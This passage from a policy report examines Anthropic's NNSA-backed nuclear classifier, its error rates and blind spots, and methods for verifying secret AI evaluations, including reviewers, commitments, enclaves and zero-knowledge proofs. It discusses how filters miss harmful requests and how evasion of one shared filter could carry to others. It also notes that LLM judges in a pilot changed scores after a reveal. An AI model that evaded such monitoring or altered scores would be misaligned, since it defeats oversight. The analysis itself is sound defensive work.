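At a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce about 37,000 false alarms. The true rate may be far lower, since 3.7% is the highest rate consistent with the test. That limit also assumes that real users write like the synthetic prompts. A test of 81 prompts is too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the filter would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

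The filter produced false alarms once Anthropic ran it on real conversations. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons back into the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic's existing second review step, hierarchical summarisation, looks at several flagged conversations together, and with that extra context it correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic did not report how many such conversations there were.

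The second step only covers conversations that the filter has flagged, so it can't catch harmful ones that the filter missed or never checked. If Anthropic ran the filter on 10% of traffic (an invented figure, since it has not published the real one), a filter that catches 94.8% of the harmful conversations it checks would flag only about 9.5% of all harmful conversations on Claude.

Anthropic also reported that the filter caught deliberately alarming prompts from some of its own testers, who sent them to Claude during routine work and did not know the filter was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the testers were not writing prompts for the filter. But a real weapons builder would presumably try to sound like a student, whereas the testers wanted their prompts to be alarming.

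Anthropic revised the filter after seeing its results on synthetic prompts, and has not said whether the published scores come from prompts it kept out of that process. If they don't, they probably overstate how well the filter works.

### Three separate claims

A good score on the synthetic prompts is mainly evidence that the filter matches the NNSA's list. The filter makes people safer only if two further claims are also true, and those need different evidence.

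| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| The filter matches the list | New prompts, labelled according to the list | Anthropic, or anyone else allowed to read the list |
| The list matches the classified concern | A comparison of the list with the classified material behind it | The NNSA, or other cleared people with access to that material |
| The filter reduces real risk | Measurements of how much Claude helps with weapons work, with and without the filter, and records of what happened after each alert | Anthropic and the government together, since each has only part of the evidence |

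Anthropic can make progress on the first row without asking anyone. It could hire physicists who had no part in the project, show them the list if the terms allow it, and have them write several thousand new prompts.

Anthropic can't check whether the NNSA's list of warning signs matches the classified concern behind it. If the NNSA left out a sign because even mentioning it would reveal a secret, Anthropic would have no way of knowing. The omission might be sensible, but the filter would still miss what that sign would have caught.

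Whether the filter reduces real risk is the hardest question to answer. Even a perfect filter does little if nobody acts on its alerts, or if the user moves to another company's model. Outside testers could measure some of this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that CAISI and UK AISI tested the model before release, including its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities and some of its safeguards. The card's short description of the testing does not mention the nuclear filter, and a British institute may not have access to the American secrets behind the list.

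### When one body supplies the indicators, examples and label check

The NNSA wrote the indicators, supplied the example prompts and confirmed the labels. If it overlooked something when writing the indicators, it could easily overlook the same thing in the examples. Anthropic would then generate no test prompts about it, so checking the labels would not reveal the omission.

Suppose, as an invented case, that harmful conversations come in five equally common types and the list covers four. The filter catches 94.8% of those four types and, by luck, 10% of the fifth. Its real detection rate is:

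0.8 × 94.8% + 0.2 × 10% = about 78%

The test result would still be 94.8%, and repeating the test with ten thousand more prompts generated from the same examples would reduce the margin of error without correcting the figure.

The same problem can hide false alarms. If an indicator is so broad that it flags some ordinary reactor questions as signs of weapons work, the test counts those flags as correct detections.

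The NNSA's check could still catch cases where Anthropic had misread the list or generated a "harmful" prompt that any nuclear engineer would recognise as coursework. It would be more useful if the NNSA's reviewers labelled prompts from their own knowledge, without looking at the list or the filter's scores, because their disagreements could then expose gaps in the list. Anthropic describes the NNSA as confirming expected labels, which suggests the reviewers knew the intended answers.

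Conversations that neither side wrote can reveal types of mistakes that a synthetic test misses. The synthetic test missed the false alarms about the Middle East, for example, even though questions about nuclear weapons in the news seem an obvious thing to include.

An agency could get some of the same benefit by dividing the work. One national laboratory could write the indicators while another wrote test prompts directly from the classified concern, without seeing those indicators. If the prompts were classified, the agency could run a copy of the filter on its own computers and return only the number of misses in each broad category. Two laboratories whose staff have the same training may share some blind spots, but they are less likely to share all of them.

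### Heidy Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf objected to the whole premise in the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025). She has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. According to the institute's page about the article, also titled *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is irrelevant if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

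If she is right about the training data, the year of testing is also hard to interpret. Testers who fail to get secrets out of a model may have asked the wrong questions, or the model may not contain any. The failure alone would not show that their questions covered the danger well, so it would be weak support for a list of indicators based on those questions.

Anthropic's filter also does much less than what nuclear specialists usually call "safeguards", because it checks only conversations with the company's own chatbot. In nuclear regulation, safeguards aim to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting the misuse of material or technology early, according to AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025).

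A model could help a weapons programme without knowing any secrets. Much of the relevant physics and engineering is public, but scattered and difficult. A model that finds the right papers, explains them, checks calculations and suggests why an experiment failed could save a team months of work, even if every fact it uses is public. This becomes more plausible as models get better at reasoning, and Anthropic cited growing capability as a reason for the project. The filter also looks for dangerous requests, so if someone is seriously trying to build a weapon, an alert could be useful even when Claude's answer is worthless.

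The disagreement is about how much an unfiltered model adds to what a determined team could get from public sources. A study could compare a group using the model with a group using only textbooks and search engines, and have experts with security clearances grade their work. If the NNSA measured this during its pilot, Anthropic has not released the result. Khlaaf's objection is therefore a good reason not to credit the filter with preventing anything in 2025. But the process took over a year, and it would be reckless to wait until a model is clearly dangerous before starting, so the objection is a much weaker reason not to build a filter.

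### Sharing the filter, and the dispute of 2026

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that developers also use to pass warnings to each other. It also offered its resources to other leading AI companies. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, but the announcements do not name any that had agreed to.

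A company that did adopt it would need to measure both error rates again, because its users may write differently, for example in other languages or mostly through automated tools. If several companies copied the same indicators, they would also copy any gaps in them, and someone who learned to avoid one filter could probably avoid the rest. It might be better for each company to build its own filter from the shared list and exchange the prompts that its filter missed.

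The partnership became less certain in 2026. In late February, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The company had refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The statement did not address the future of the work on the filter. The Pentagon separately labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in September the company lost its legal fight against the label (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

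None of this stops the filter from running on Anthropic's computers. But if the NNSA withdrew, Anthropic would lose the only partner it has named that can tell it when the list is out of date.

Anthropic has meanwhile been adding its own expertise. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July 2026 job advertisement for an enforcement analyst specialising in radiological and nuclear harms. Such an analyst could judge difficult alerts and write test prompts that don't start from the NNSA's examples, but couldn't compare the list with the classified information behind it without the right clearance and access.

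### Turning restricted advice into a specification

Other developers can use the same basic method and fix some of its weaknesses. The aim is a specification that ordinary engineers may read and test, even though the reasons for it stay secret.

Take the earlier invented finding about stolen passwords, which reached the filter team only as "be careful with passwords". A usable specification might look like this:

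| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Flag requests for help collecting stored passwords from computers that the user does not appear to control |
| Harmful example | A user wants to gather saved passwords from every machine on another company's network |
| Closest harmless examples | A user has forgotten the password to her own laptop; a company's security team is testing its own server |
| Action | Send to a human reviewer; do not block automatically |
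| Error limits | Catch at least 90% of harmful conversations; flag no more than 0.1% of harmless ones |
| Next refresh | 1 March, or earlier if the model changes |

The developer can produce and test such a document in seven steps.

1. **Ask for signs that a filter can detect.** "Hostile intent" is no use to an engineer, while "asks how to hide the activity from the computer's owner" is. If the originator has already written a releasable version of its finding, the developer can start from that.

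2. **Write the rule with its closest harmless neighbours.** The originator may know exactly what an attacker would ask but have little idea what students, nurses or system administrators ask every day. The developer has to supply most of the harmless examples.

3. **Get written permission to circulate the text.** The originator should confirm that the whole specification, including the examples, is free of restrictions. If it agrees only to a limited readership, the specification has to stay in the compartment.

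4. **Use several sources of test prompts.** Some can come from the originator's examples. Others should come from specialists who have seen neither the examples nor the rule and know only the general subject. This is much like building a proxy test, except that the developer is testing a filter instead of a model's abilities. It should lock away part of the set and use that part only for the final score.

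5. **Label the prompts before running the filter.** Two people should label each one separately, and the originator should label a sample without seeing their answers. Prompts on which they disagree often show that the rule is unclear.

6. **Choose the number of prompts from the error limits.** If the filter catches 29 harmful prompts out of 29, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of such prompts. Showing that it flags no more than 0.1% of harmless ones takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. The Anthropic test had the opposite balance, with nearly three harmful prompts for every harmless one. Harmless prompts are also easier to obtain, because most of them don't require any secrets to write.

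7. **Run the filter silently first.** For a few weeks it should only record what it would have flagged. Staff then review those conversations, along with some that scored just below the limit, where missed cases are most likely to turn up. A purely random sample of unflagged conversations would contain almost nothing harmful.

The developer should refresh the specification on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months. It should also do so whenever it releases a much more capable model, the originator corrects its finding, testers get past the filter, or the number of alerts changes sharply without an obvious cause. A sudden rise in alerts might come from an attack or just a news story. At each refresh, the developer should run the old test set as well as new prompts, because a change that stops false alarms about the news could also let real cases through.

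If the originator stops answering, the developer can keep the filter but should record when someone with access to the secret last confirmed the rule. The developer can still use its own evidence to correct false alarms. It should be more cautious about deleting an indicator that never seems to match anything, because the reason for including it may be in the part the developer was not allowed to read.

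## Having someone else check what the developer may not see

When a developer can't read the questions behind a score or the reasons behind an indicator, it can ask for a check by someone who is allowed to. The checker needs the originator's consent, and may be able to tell the developer very little afterwards. The developer and the originator should therefore agree on which questions she will answer, and in what form, before she reads anything.

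### Five possible checkers

| Checker | Who appoints her | What she may see | What she may tell the developer | Where her independence fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared employee | The developer nominates her, and the government clears her | Whatever the agency briefs her on | Details to cleared colleagues who need them; only approved wording to others | Her employer wants to release the model, and the agency can end her access |
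| Cleared outside expert | The developer or the agency, ideally both | The material named in her agreement | A short report that the originator has reviewed for secrets | She may hope for more work from whoever chose her |
| Another government body | Its own leadership | Whatever the originator shares with it | Whatever both bodies agree to release | Both bodies may answer to the same president |
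| Inspector general | For the NSA, the president with the Senate's consent | Nearly all of the agency's records | Nothing beyond what the office publishes, unless the agency agrees | The president can dismiss the inspector general |
| Allied institute | Its own government | The model, if the developer gives access; American secrets only with American consent | Its own findings, minus anything it received in confidence | It depends on developers for access to models |

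A cleared employee is probably the best person to notice that the agency tested the wrong version of the model, because she knows the product. Her approval won't persuade many people outside the company, though, and she may hesitate to criticise an agency that controls her access.

An outside expert is better placed to judge the test itself, but a suitable one is hard to find. Most people who know enough about nuclear weapons or government hacking to review a secret test have worked for the agencies that write such tests. It helps if each side can reject the other's candidate. British courts have a comparable figure, the special advocate, who reads secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not see it. Unlike a special advocate, a test reviewer shouldn't represent either side.

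CAISI would be an obvious government body to check an NSA test, but it has few staff, and any who had helped write the tasks would be reviewing their own work.

An inspector general can read far more than the others, but is usually slow and chooses what to investigate. The Homeland Security inspector general's 2022 report on CISA's threat indicators covered 2019 and 2020. A similar delay would make a review useless to a company deciding whether to release a model next month.

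Allied institutes can be much faster. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, the UK AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to judge Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and it published an evaluation within a week. The institute ran its own test, so the results could serve as a second opinion on what Mythos can do, but they couldn't show whether an American agency's secret test had faulty questions.

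The institute also works closely with the companies it tests, which take part voluntarily. Google DeepMind (2025), for instance, announced it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute and publish joint reports. A company that disliked a finding could presumably share less next time. The warning about Mythos is only weak evidence that the institute resists this pressure, because Anthropic had already decided the model was too dangerous to release.

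### Auditing a sample of the test

Suppose a secret test has 600 items and the reviewer has time to check 60. She should solve each of those 60 and run the grader on both a correct and an incorrect answer, since a faulty grader is hard to spot by reading. At two hours per item, this would take about three weeks.

If 5% of all the items were faulty, her chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be:

0.95⁶⁰ = about 4.6%

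If she finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. If she finds three, her best estimate is 5%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 14%, and she should probably check more items. If a test has only 20 or 40 tasks, she can check them all.

An error rate just below 5% would still mean nearly 30 faulty items out of 600. If the model scored 47% and the grader had wrongly failed it on all of them, its corrected score would be about 52%. A clean sample is therefore much more reassuring when the score is far from the threshold.

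The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every fault. If she notices half, a clean sample of 60 shows only that the error rate is below about 10%. This is a realistic worry, since the experts who vetted FrontierMath missed errors in a large share of its problems. The agency could measure how much the reviewer misses by slipping a few deliberately broken items into her sample and counting those she finds.

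The reviewer has to draw the sample herself. If 120 of the 600 items are faulty, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them less than once in half a million tries. But if the agency picks the 60, it can take them all from the 480 sound items, and the reviewer will get the same clean result as from a perfect test. This can happen without any dishonesty, because staff who want to be helpful will tend to pick the items they have used most and documented best, which are also the least likely to be faulty.

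The agency should number the items and finalize the list before the reviewer draws her sample. Otherwise it could repair or drop an item after learning that she had chosen it. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests the same order for monitoring AI computing, with inspectors taking random samples from records that the other side has already committed to. The reviewer should also compare the number of items on the list with the number the agency graded, in case the list is incomplete.

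### A one-page unclassified report

The reviewer's findings are only useful to the developer's uncleared staff if she can put them in an unclassified report. One page is usually enough. An invented example:

> The agency and the developer chose me jointly, and the agency paid me. I reviewed the test from 9 to 27 November. The test file matched the fingerprint that the agency published on 1 August. I drew 60 of the 600 items at random, solved each one and checked the grader. I found no errors, so the error rate is probably below 5%. I ran the scoring program on the stored answers and got the reported score. The records show that the agency tested the 3 August version of the model with its misuse filter off. I did not assess whether 50% is a sensible threshold. The agency declined to show me the testers' notes, and it removed one sentence from this page.

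The originator has to check the reviewer's page for secrets, which also gives it a chance to remove criticism. The terms should let the originator remove only protected facts, and let the reviewer state that the originator removed something or refuse to sign.

If the reviewer finds errors, she should state on the page how many there are and whether correcting them would move the model across the threshold. She can often do that without describing any of the questions. The agency is more likely to accept this if it approves a blank form before either side knows whether the answers will be embarrassing.

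### Cryptographic commitments

In the example, the reviewer compared the test file with a fingerprint from August. The fingerprint is a cryptographic commitment, which prevents an agency from quietly changing the test or the threshold after seeing how a model performs.

1. Before it has access to the model, the agency puts the questions, answer key, scoring program and threshold into one file, together with a long random number.
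2. It runs the file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint with the date.
3. It tests the model.
4. A reviewer who may read the file computes the fingerprint again. If even one character has changed, the two won't match.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents. If the agency fingerprinted only the words "threshold: 50%", anyone could fingerprint the same phrase with each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

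An ordinary computer can make a commitment in seconds by fingerprinting the test. The commitment works because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same fingerprint under a good hash function, but it also depends on the reviewer checking honestly. An agency could still cheat by publishing ten fingerprints for ten thresholds and later revealing only the convenient one, so each test needs a single entry in a register that both sides can see. The fingerprint also doesn't prove that the agency used this file when it tested the model, so the reviewer has to check that from the test records.

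Researchers have proposed several versions for public benchmarks. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) recommends publishing the fingerprint of an encrypted archive of the tasks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) would have contributors commit to both a test and its scoring program, so that they couldn't pick favourable tests afterwards. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) would record commitments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. In its pilot study, language models acting as judges changed some scores after the reveal, which is a reason not to tell graders whose answers they are grading.

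In the largest recent demonstration, Anthropic's FlashProve prototype took about 39 minutes to commit to the weights of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A test file is tiny by comparison, so its size would not prevent an evaluator from committing to it. Even so, no government evaluator appears to have published a commitment to a secret test.

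### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer can put its model inside and the tester can add its questions, and neither has to show them to the other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how this works:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave from a cloud company. This lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other special power.
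2. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software inside, using a secret key from the factory. Both sides compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to run.
3. Each side sends its material in encrypted form: the developer its weights and the code that runs the model, the tester its questions and grading code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret parts, as long as the software confirms that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
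5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to whoever they agreed should get it, and shuts down.

An early prototype was slow and expensive. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The Amazon enclave it used had no graphics processor and produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure matches its price for a plain processor without an enclave.

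They also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave, and it scored 51.4% on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. The enclave could prove exactly which model it had tested, but a developer would want to release a slightly different one.

In the 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues used an Nvidia H100 graphics processor to test a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never run on any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, which wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither tester could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the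 prompts or the replies. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 article by Nvidia. They do not report how many prompts the testers ran or how the model scored. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

In principle, a cloud company and a chip maker would have to work together to break the secrecy. In this pilot, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model. Its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and the testers could not fully inspect it or limit it to approved functions. AVERI knew about this code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot is good evidence that a large developer and a government-backed tester can make the method work, but the testers still had to trust Google for part of their protection.

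An agency with a classified test would probably want the enclave in its own building. It would also worry about undiscovered flaws in the chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, which makes a false result harder to produce. But it also makes a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the enclaves would expose the secrets.

Government evaluators have little experience with this method. In 2024, the UK institute and Anthropic tried it with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Singapore's test was the first in which both sides had secrets. In the United States, NIST is researching secure evaluations with OpenMined but has not reported using an enclave to test a developer's unreleased model.

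### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. It doesn't require trust in a chip maker. FlashProve uses one to show a customer which model wrote a reply:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights and publishes the commitment.
2. It answers a prompt and records the intermediate numbers in the calculation.
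3. Software turns the record into equations between polynomials, which hold only if each step follows correctly from the one before.
4. The software checks the equations at random points that the provider can't choose, and adds random numbers to hide the weights.
5. The customer checks the finished proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

Random points are enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If a false equation has degree one million and the software picks one of 2⁶⁴ possible points, the chance that the equation happens to hold there is at most:

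1,000,000 / 2⁶⁴ = less than one in ten trillion

Anthropic's test of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick is the largest zero-knowledge demonstration in the recent work. Help Net Security reports that one H100 proved about 110 tokens a second, and that the proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. Proving took at least 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. At the reported rate, FlashProve would need about nine seconds, although the hardware may not have been the same.

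At that speed, a 600-question chemistry test would be practical. If each question and answer fitted into 1,024 tokens, one processor could make all the proofs in about an hour and a half, and checking them one after another would take just under three hours. But in a hacking test, the model may work for hours and produce far more text than FlashProve can handle.

FlashProve's proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, which can give slightly different results on different hardware. FlashProve uses a version with whole numbers and no random choice of words. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched that version's first choice at every word. If an agency tested the ordinary model, the proof might fail even if the agency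 did nothing wrong.

Two other systems make different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. It isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the whole-number copy by checking random parts of the calculation the provider actually ran, but under the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass.

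*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that also checks only part of the work. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for an older system, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights.

The trust assumptions are mostly about mathematics and software. Anthropic's team used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to verify the security of FlashProve's protocol. The fast program that people would use has no such guarantee, and the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the code match. Infobae adds that the time it takes to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

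None of these systems can yet prove the result of a secret test. FlashProve hides the weights, but the person checking the proof sees the prompt and the reply. For a secret test, the proof would also have to hide the questions and show that the grader scored the answers correctly. Whoever makes the proof needs both the weights and the questions. An agency that holds a copy of the model could make it, but a developer and an agency that want to keep their secrets from each other would still need an enclave or a similar method.

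FlashProve might sooner help with the simpler problem of showing that the model an agency tested is the one the public is using. For now, zero-knowledge proofs of large language models exist only as research, and no government evaluator has reported using them. FlashProve's repository describes it as an unmaintained research artefact.

### Bad questions and arbitrary thresholds

All three methods can show that an agency ran the test as stated, but not that the questions were sound or the threshold sensible.

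The grader for one SWE-bench task required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions. An agency could commit to that task in advance, run it in an enclave and prove every step of the arithmetic. The fingerprint would match and the proof would be valid, but the grader would still fail a model that had solved the problem, and someone has to read the task to find this kind of mistake.

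A commitment can make a mistake harder to fix, because correcting even one question changes the fingerprint. The agency should therefore publish a new fingerprint with each correction and keep the old file, so that the reviewer can compare the two versions and see whether the change favoured a particular result.

A threshold needs different evidence. If an agency fixes 50% in August and never changes it, the commitment proves that it didn't adjust the number to suit a particular model. But the agency may have chosen 50% only because it is a round number. A reviewer would have to ask what models that score 40% and 60% can do against a realistic target, and whether the difference is large enough to justify treating them differently.

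## Asking for a correction, a lower classification or release

If an outside reviewer finds a faulty grader, only the agency can correct its own report or let an uncleared engineer read a sentence from it. The developer has to ask for something the agency can agree to, and know where to go if the agency refuses or doesn't reply.

### Six requests, from easiest to hardest

| Request | What the developer gains | What the originator gives up |
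|---|---|---|
| Correct an error | A more reliable finding | Nothing secret, because the corrected report keeps its marking |
| Clarify the scope | The models, safeguards and tasks the finding covers | A few facts about the test |
| Permit one more reader or use | For example, access for the engineer who can fix the filter | Some control over who knows |
| Issue a releasable version | Text that uncleared staff can act on | The conclusion, but not how the agency reached it |
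| Downgrade the document | More cleared readers for the whole report | Stronger protection for everything in the report |
| Declassify the document | No need for a clearance to read it | All protection that depends on classification |

This order is only a rule of thumb. An agency may resist an embarrassing correction, and moving a report from Top Secret to Secret doesn't help a company whose only cleared employees can already read Top Secret material. Even declassification may not let the developer publish, because the agency can still withhold a report that contains, say, another company's trade secrets.

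US procedures for challenging a classification deal with the marking, not with whether the finding is true. The Information Quality Act of 2000 lets affected people ask federal agencies to correct mistakes, so a developer could use it if CAISI published a report that named the wrong model. But the Act covers information that agencies distribute to the public, which probably excludes a finding sent privately to one company. For a private finding, the developer has to rely on persuasion, or on a correction clause if it negotiated one.

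A correction request should describe one error, give the evidence and ask a question the agency can answer briefly. An invented example:

> Your finding refers to the 3 August version of our model, but according to our records, about 40% of your requests between 10 and 21 August went to the 20 July version. Which version produced the score, and does the result change if you exclude requests to the other version?

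The developer should protect the request as carefully as the finding, because it repeats part of it.

### Why a sentence is easier to get than a document

Suppose a secret report contains 200 separate facts, and each has a 1% chance of giving away something the agency must protect. If the chances are independent, the probability that the whole report is safe to release is:

0.99²⁰⁰ = about 13%

Now suppose the developer asks only for this sentence: "The 3 August model, without its misuse filter, can exploit some known flaws in web software." It contains about three facts, so the probability that it is safe is:

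0.99³ = about 97%

The agency could black out the dangerous facts in the full report, but an official would have to read all 200 pages to find them. If several agencies contributed, each would have to review its own part. One official may be able to approve a single sentence in an afternoon.

The classification rules also support this kind of request. Under section 1.6(g) of Executive Order 13526, officials should prepare a version at the lowest possible classification, or an unclassified one, "whenever practicable". If only a small part of a document is classified, they should put that part in a separate addendum where practicable. Section 2.1(c) applies the same rule to people who summarise material that someone else classified.

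A cleared employee should check the portion markings first. Agencies must normally show which parts of a document are classified and at what level, so the sentence the filter team needs may already be marked unclassified. She should still confirm that no other restriction applies before she passes it on.

The developer can help by drafting the sentence, since it knows what its engineers need. But if it submits five alternative drafts, the agency may suspect an attempt to learn the secret, because approving one and rejecting the others would reveal which is true. A single draft, with an explanation of what the engineers will do with it, is less likely to raise that suspicion.

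A developer should usually ask for text its own staff may read before asking for text the public may read. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI continued its internal evaluations. A request for a public summary could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the text, even when a request for a private one might succeed.

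The developer can also try to negotiate when the classification expires. Under Executive Order 13526, an official who can't settle on an earlier date or event normally marks information for declassification after 10 years, or up to 25 if it will stay sensitive for longer. An AI model may be obsolete within two years, so the developer could suggest an event instead, such as the day the agency retires the test questions.

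### Formal challenges by authorised holders

A president can replace the classification rules by issuing a new order, so a developer should check which order applies before citing one. Executive Order 13526 still appears to be in force. *The Protection of Classified Information* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) noted that neither the first Trump administration nor the Biden administration had issued a new order. The Central Intelligence Agency's rule on classification challenges, *32 CFR Part 1907*, still cited section 1.8 of Executive Order 13526 in August 2026.

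Section 1.8 allows authorised holders, including those outside the agency, to challenge a classification that they believe in good faith to be improper. The detailed procedure is in 32 CFR 2001.14, a regulation that Information Security Oversight Office's *Classification Challenges* summarises. The office, known as ISOO, is the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system. A challenge works as follows:

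1. The holder writes to an official who has the power to classify that information. She need only question why it is classified, or why it is classified at that level.
2. The agency sends a first written response within 60 days. If it can't, it must acknowledge the challenge and give a date for its answer.
3. If the agency refuses, it must explain how to appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several agencies.
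4. If the agency hasn't answered within 120 days, the holder can send the challenge to the panel herself.

The challenge can be short, but a longer one is probably more persuasive. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may not classify information to hide an administrative error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. If there is significant doubt that information needs to be classified, they must leave it unclassified. Under the order, this last rule creates no right that a court can enforce.

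An agency has 60 days to give its first response to a formal challenge. Under Executive Order 14409, developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, so the model could be out before that response is due. A formal challenge is more useful for a finding that will affect several future models. ISOO encourages informal questions, which may produce an answer sooner and don't prevent a formal challenge later.

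ISOO also explains that an agency does not have to process a challenge to information that someone else challenged in the past two years, or that is the subject of a pending lawsuit. A careless first challenge could therefore block a better one. Agencies must handle challenges separately from freedom of information requests, so a challenge does not have to wait behind them.

Agencies must ensure that nobody retaliates against a holder for a good-faith challenge. This should protect the clearance of an engineer who makes one. If the agency instead invited her employer to fewer voluntary tests, retaliation would be harder to show, because the agency never had to offer those tests.

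### The contractor's route

Companies with facility clearances have a similar route under 32 CFR part 117, the industrial security rule. They can challenge unnecessary classification, the wrong classification level, and improper or inadequate classification guidance. A developer could challenge the guidance if it accepts the marking but can't tell which of its own test results it must protect.

The company first discusses the problem with the agency that awarded the contract. If that fails, it files a written challenge that identifies the issue, gives reasons and recommends a solution. Until the agency decides, the company has to protect the information at the current or proposed level, whichever is higher.

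If the company has no answer after 60 days, it can ask for help from the agency that supervises its clearance. After 120 days, it can go to the appeals panel. The rule forbids the government from taking adverse action over a challenge, and a company that thinks it has done so can report it to ISOO.

This route suits a developer with a classified contract. A company that only volunteers for tests may have no contracting agency to write to, so a cleared employee would probably have to use section 1.8.

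### Declassification review and the appeals panel

Anyone, with or without a clearance, can request a mandatory declassification review under section 3.5 of the order. The agency must examine whether the document still needs to be classified and release whatever no longer does, unless another law protects it. The requester must describe the document well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort.

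The section doesn't cover information that the current president's White House staff originated, documents involved in a pending lawsuit, or certain operational files that Congress has exempted from searches. An intelligence agency might keep some test records in those operational files. It may also refuse to confirm that a document exists if the document's existence is classified.

| Route | Who may use it | First deadline | Where an appeal goes |
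|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1.8 challenge | Authorised holders | 60 days | The appeals panel |
| Contractor's challenge | Cleared contractors | 60 days, then help from the supervising agency | The appeals panel |
| Mandatory declassification review | Anyone who can describe the document | One year | The agency, then the appeals panel |
| Freedom of information request | Anyone | 20 working days | The agency, then a federal court |

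Agencies often miss these deadlines, especially the last one.

The appeals panel is more independent than the official who classified the document, but its members still come from the government. They represent the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA joins them for cases about its own information. If the panel orders a document declassified, the head of the agency can appeal to the president.

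The panel began work in 1996, and in most of the documents it has decided since then, it has released at least some text that the agency wanted to withhold. But those documents were mainly historical papers, such as decades-old diplomatic cables, so this record is weak evidence of how the panel would treat last month's hacking test. Appeals can also wait for years, by which time a developer would probably have stopped using the model.

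Some officials can declassify information without any of these procedures. *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that President Trump had given one official very wide discretion, and that this raised fears of exposing intelligence secrets. A company with the right contacts might get a document released this way, but it would have no right to a decision, and the same official could release information the company wanted the government to protect.

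### When a developer has heard only a summary

An agency might tell an uncleared chief executive over the phone that her model "raised serious concerns" on a classified test. She may not be able to challenge the report's classification, because section 1.8 allows only authorised holders to do so and she has never held the report.

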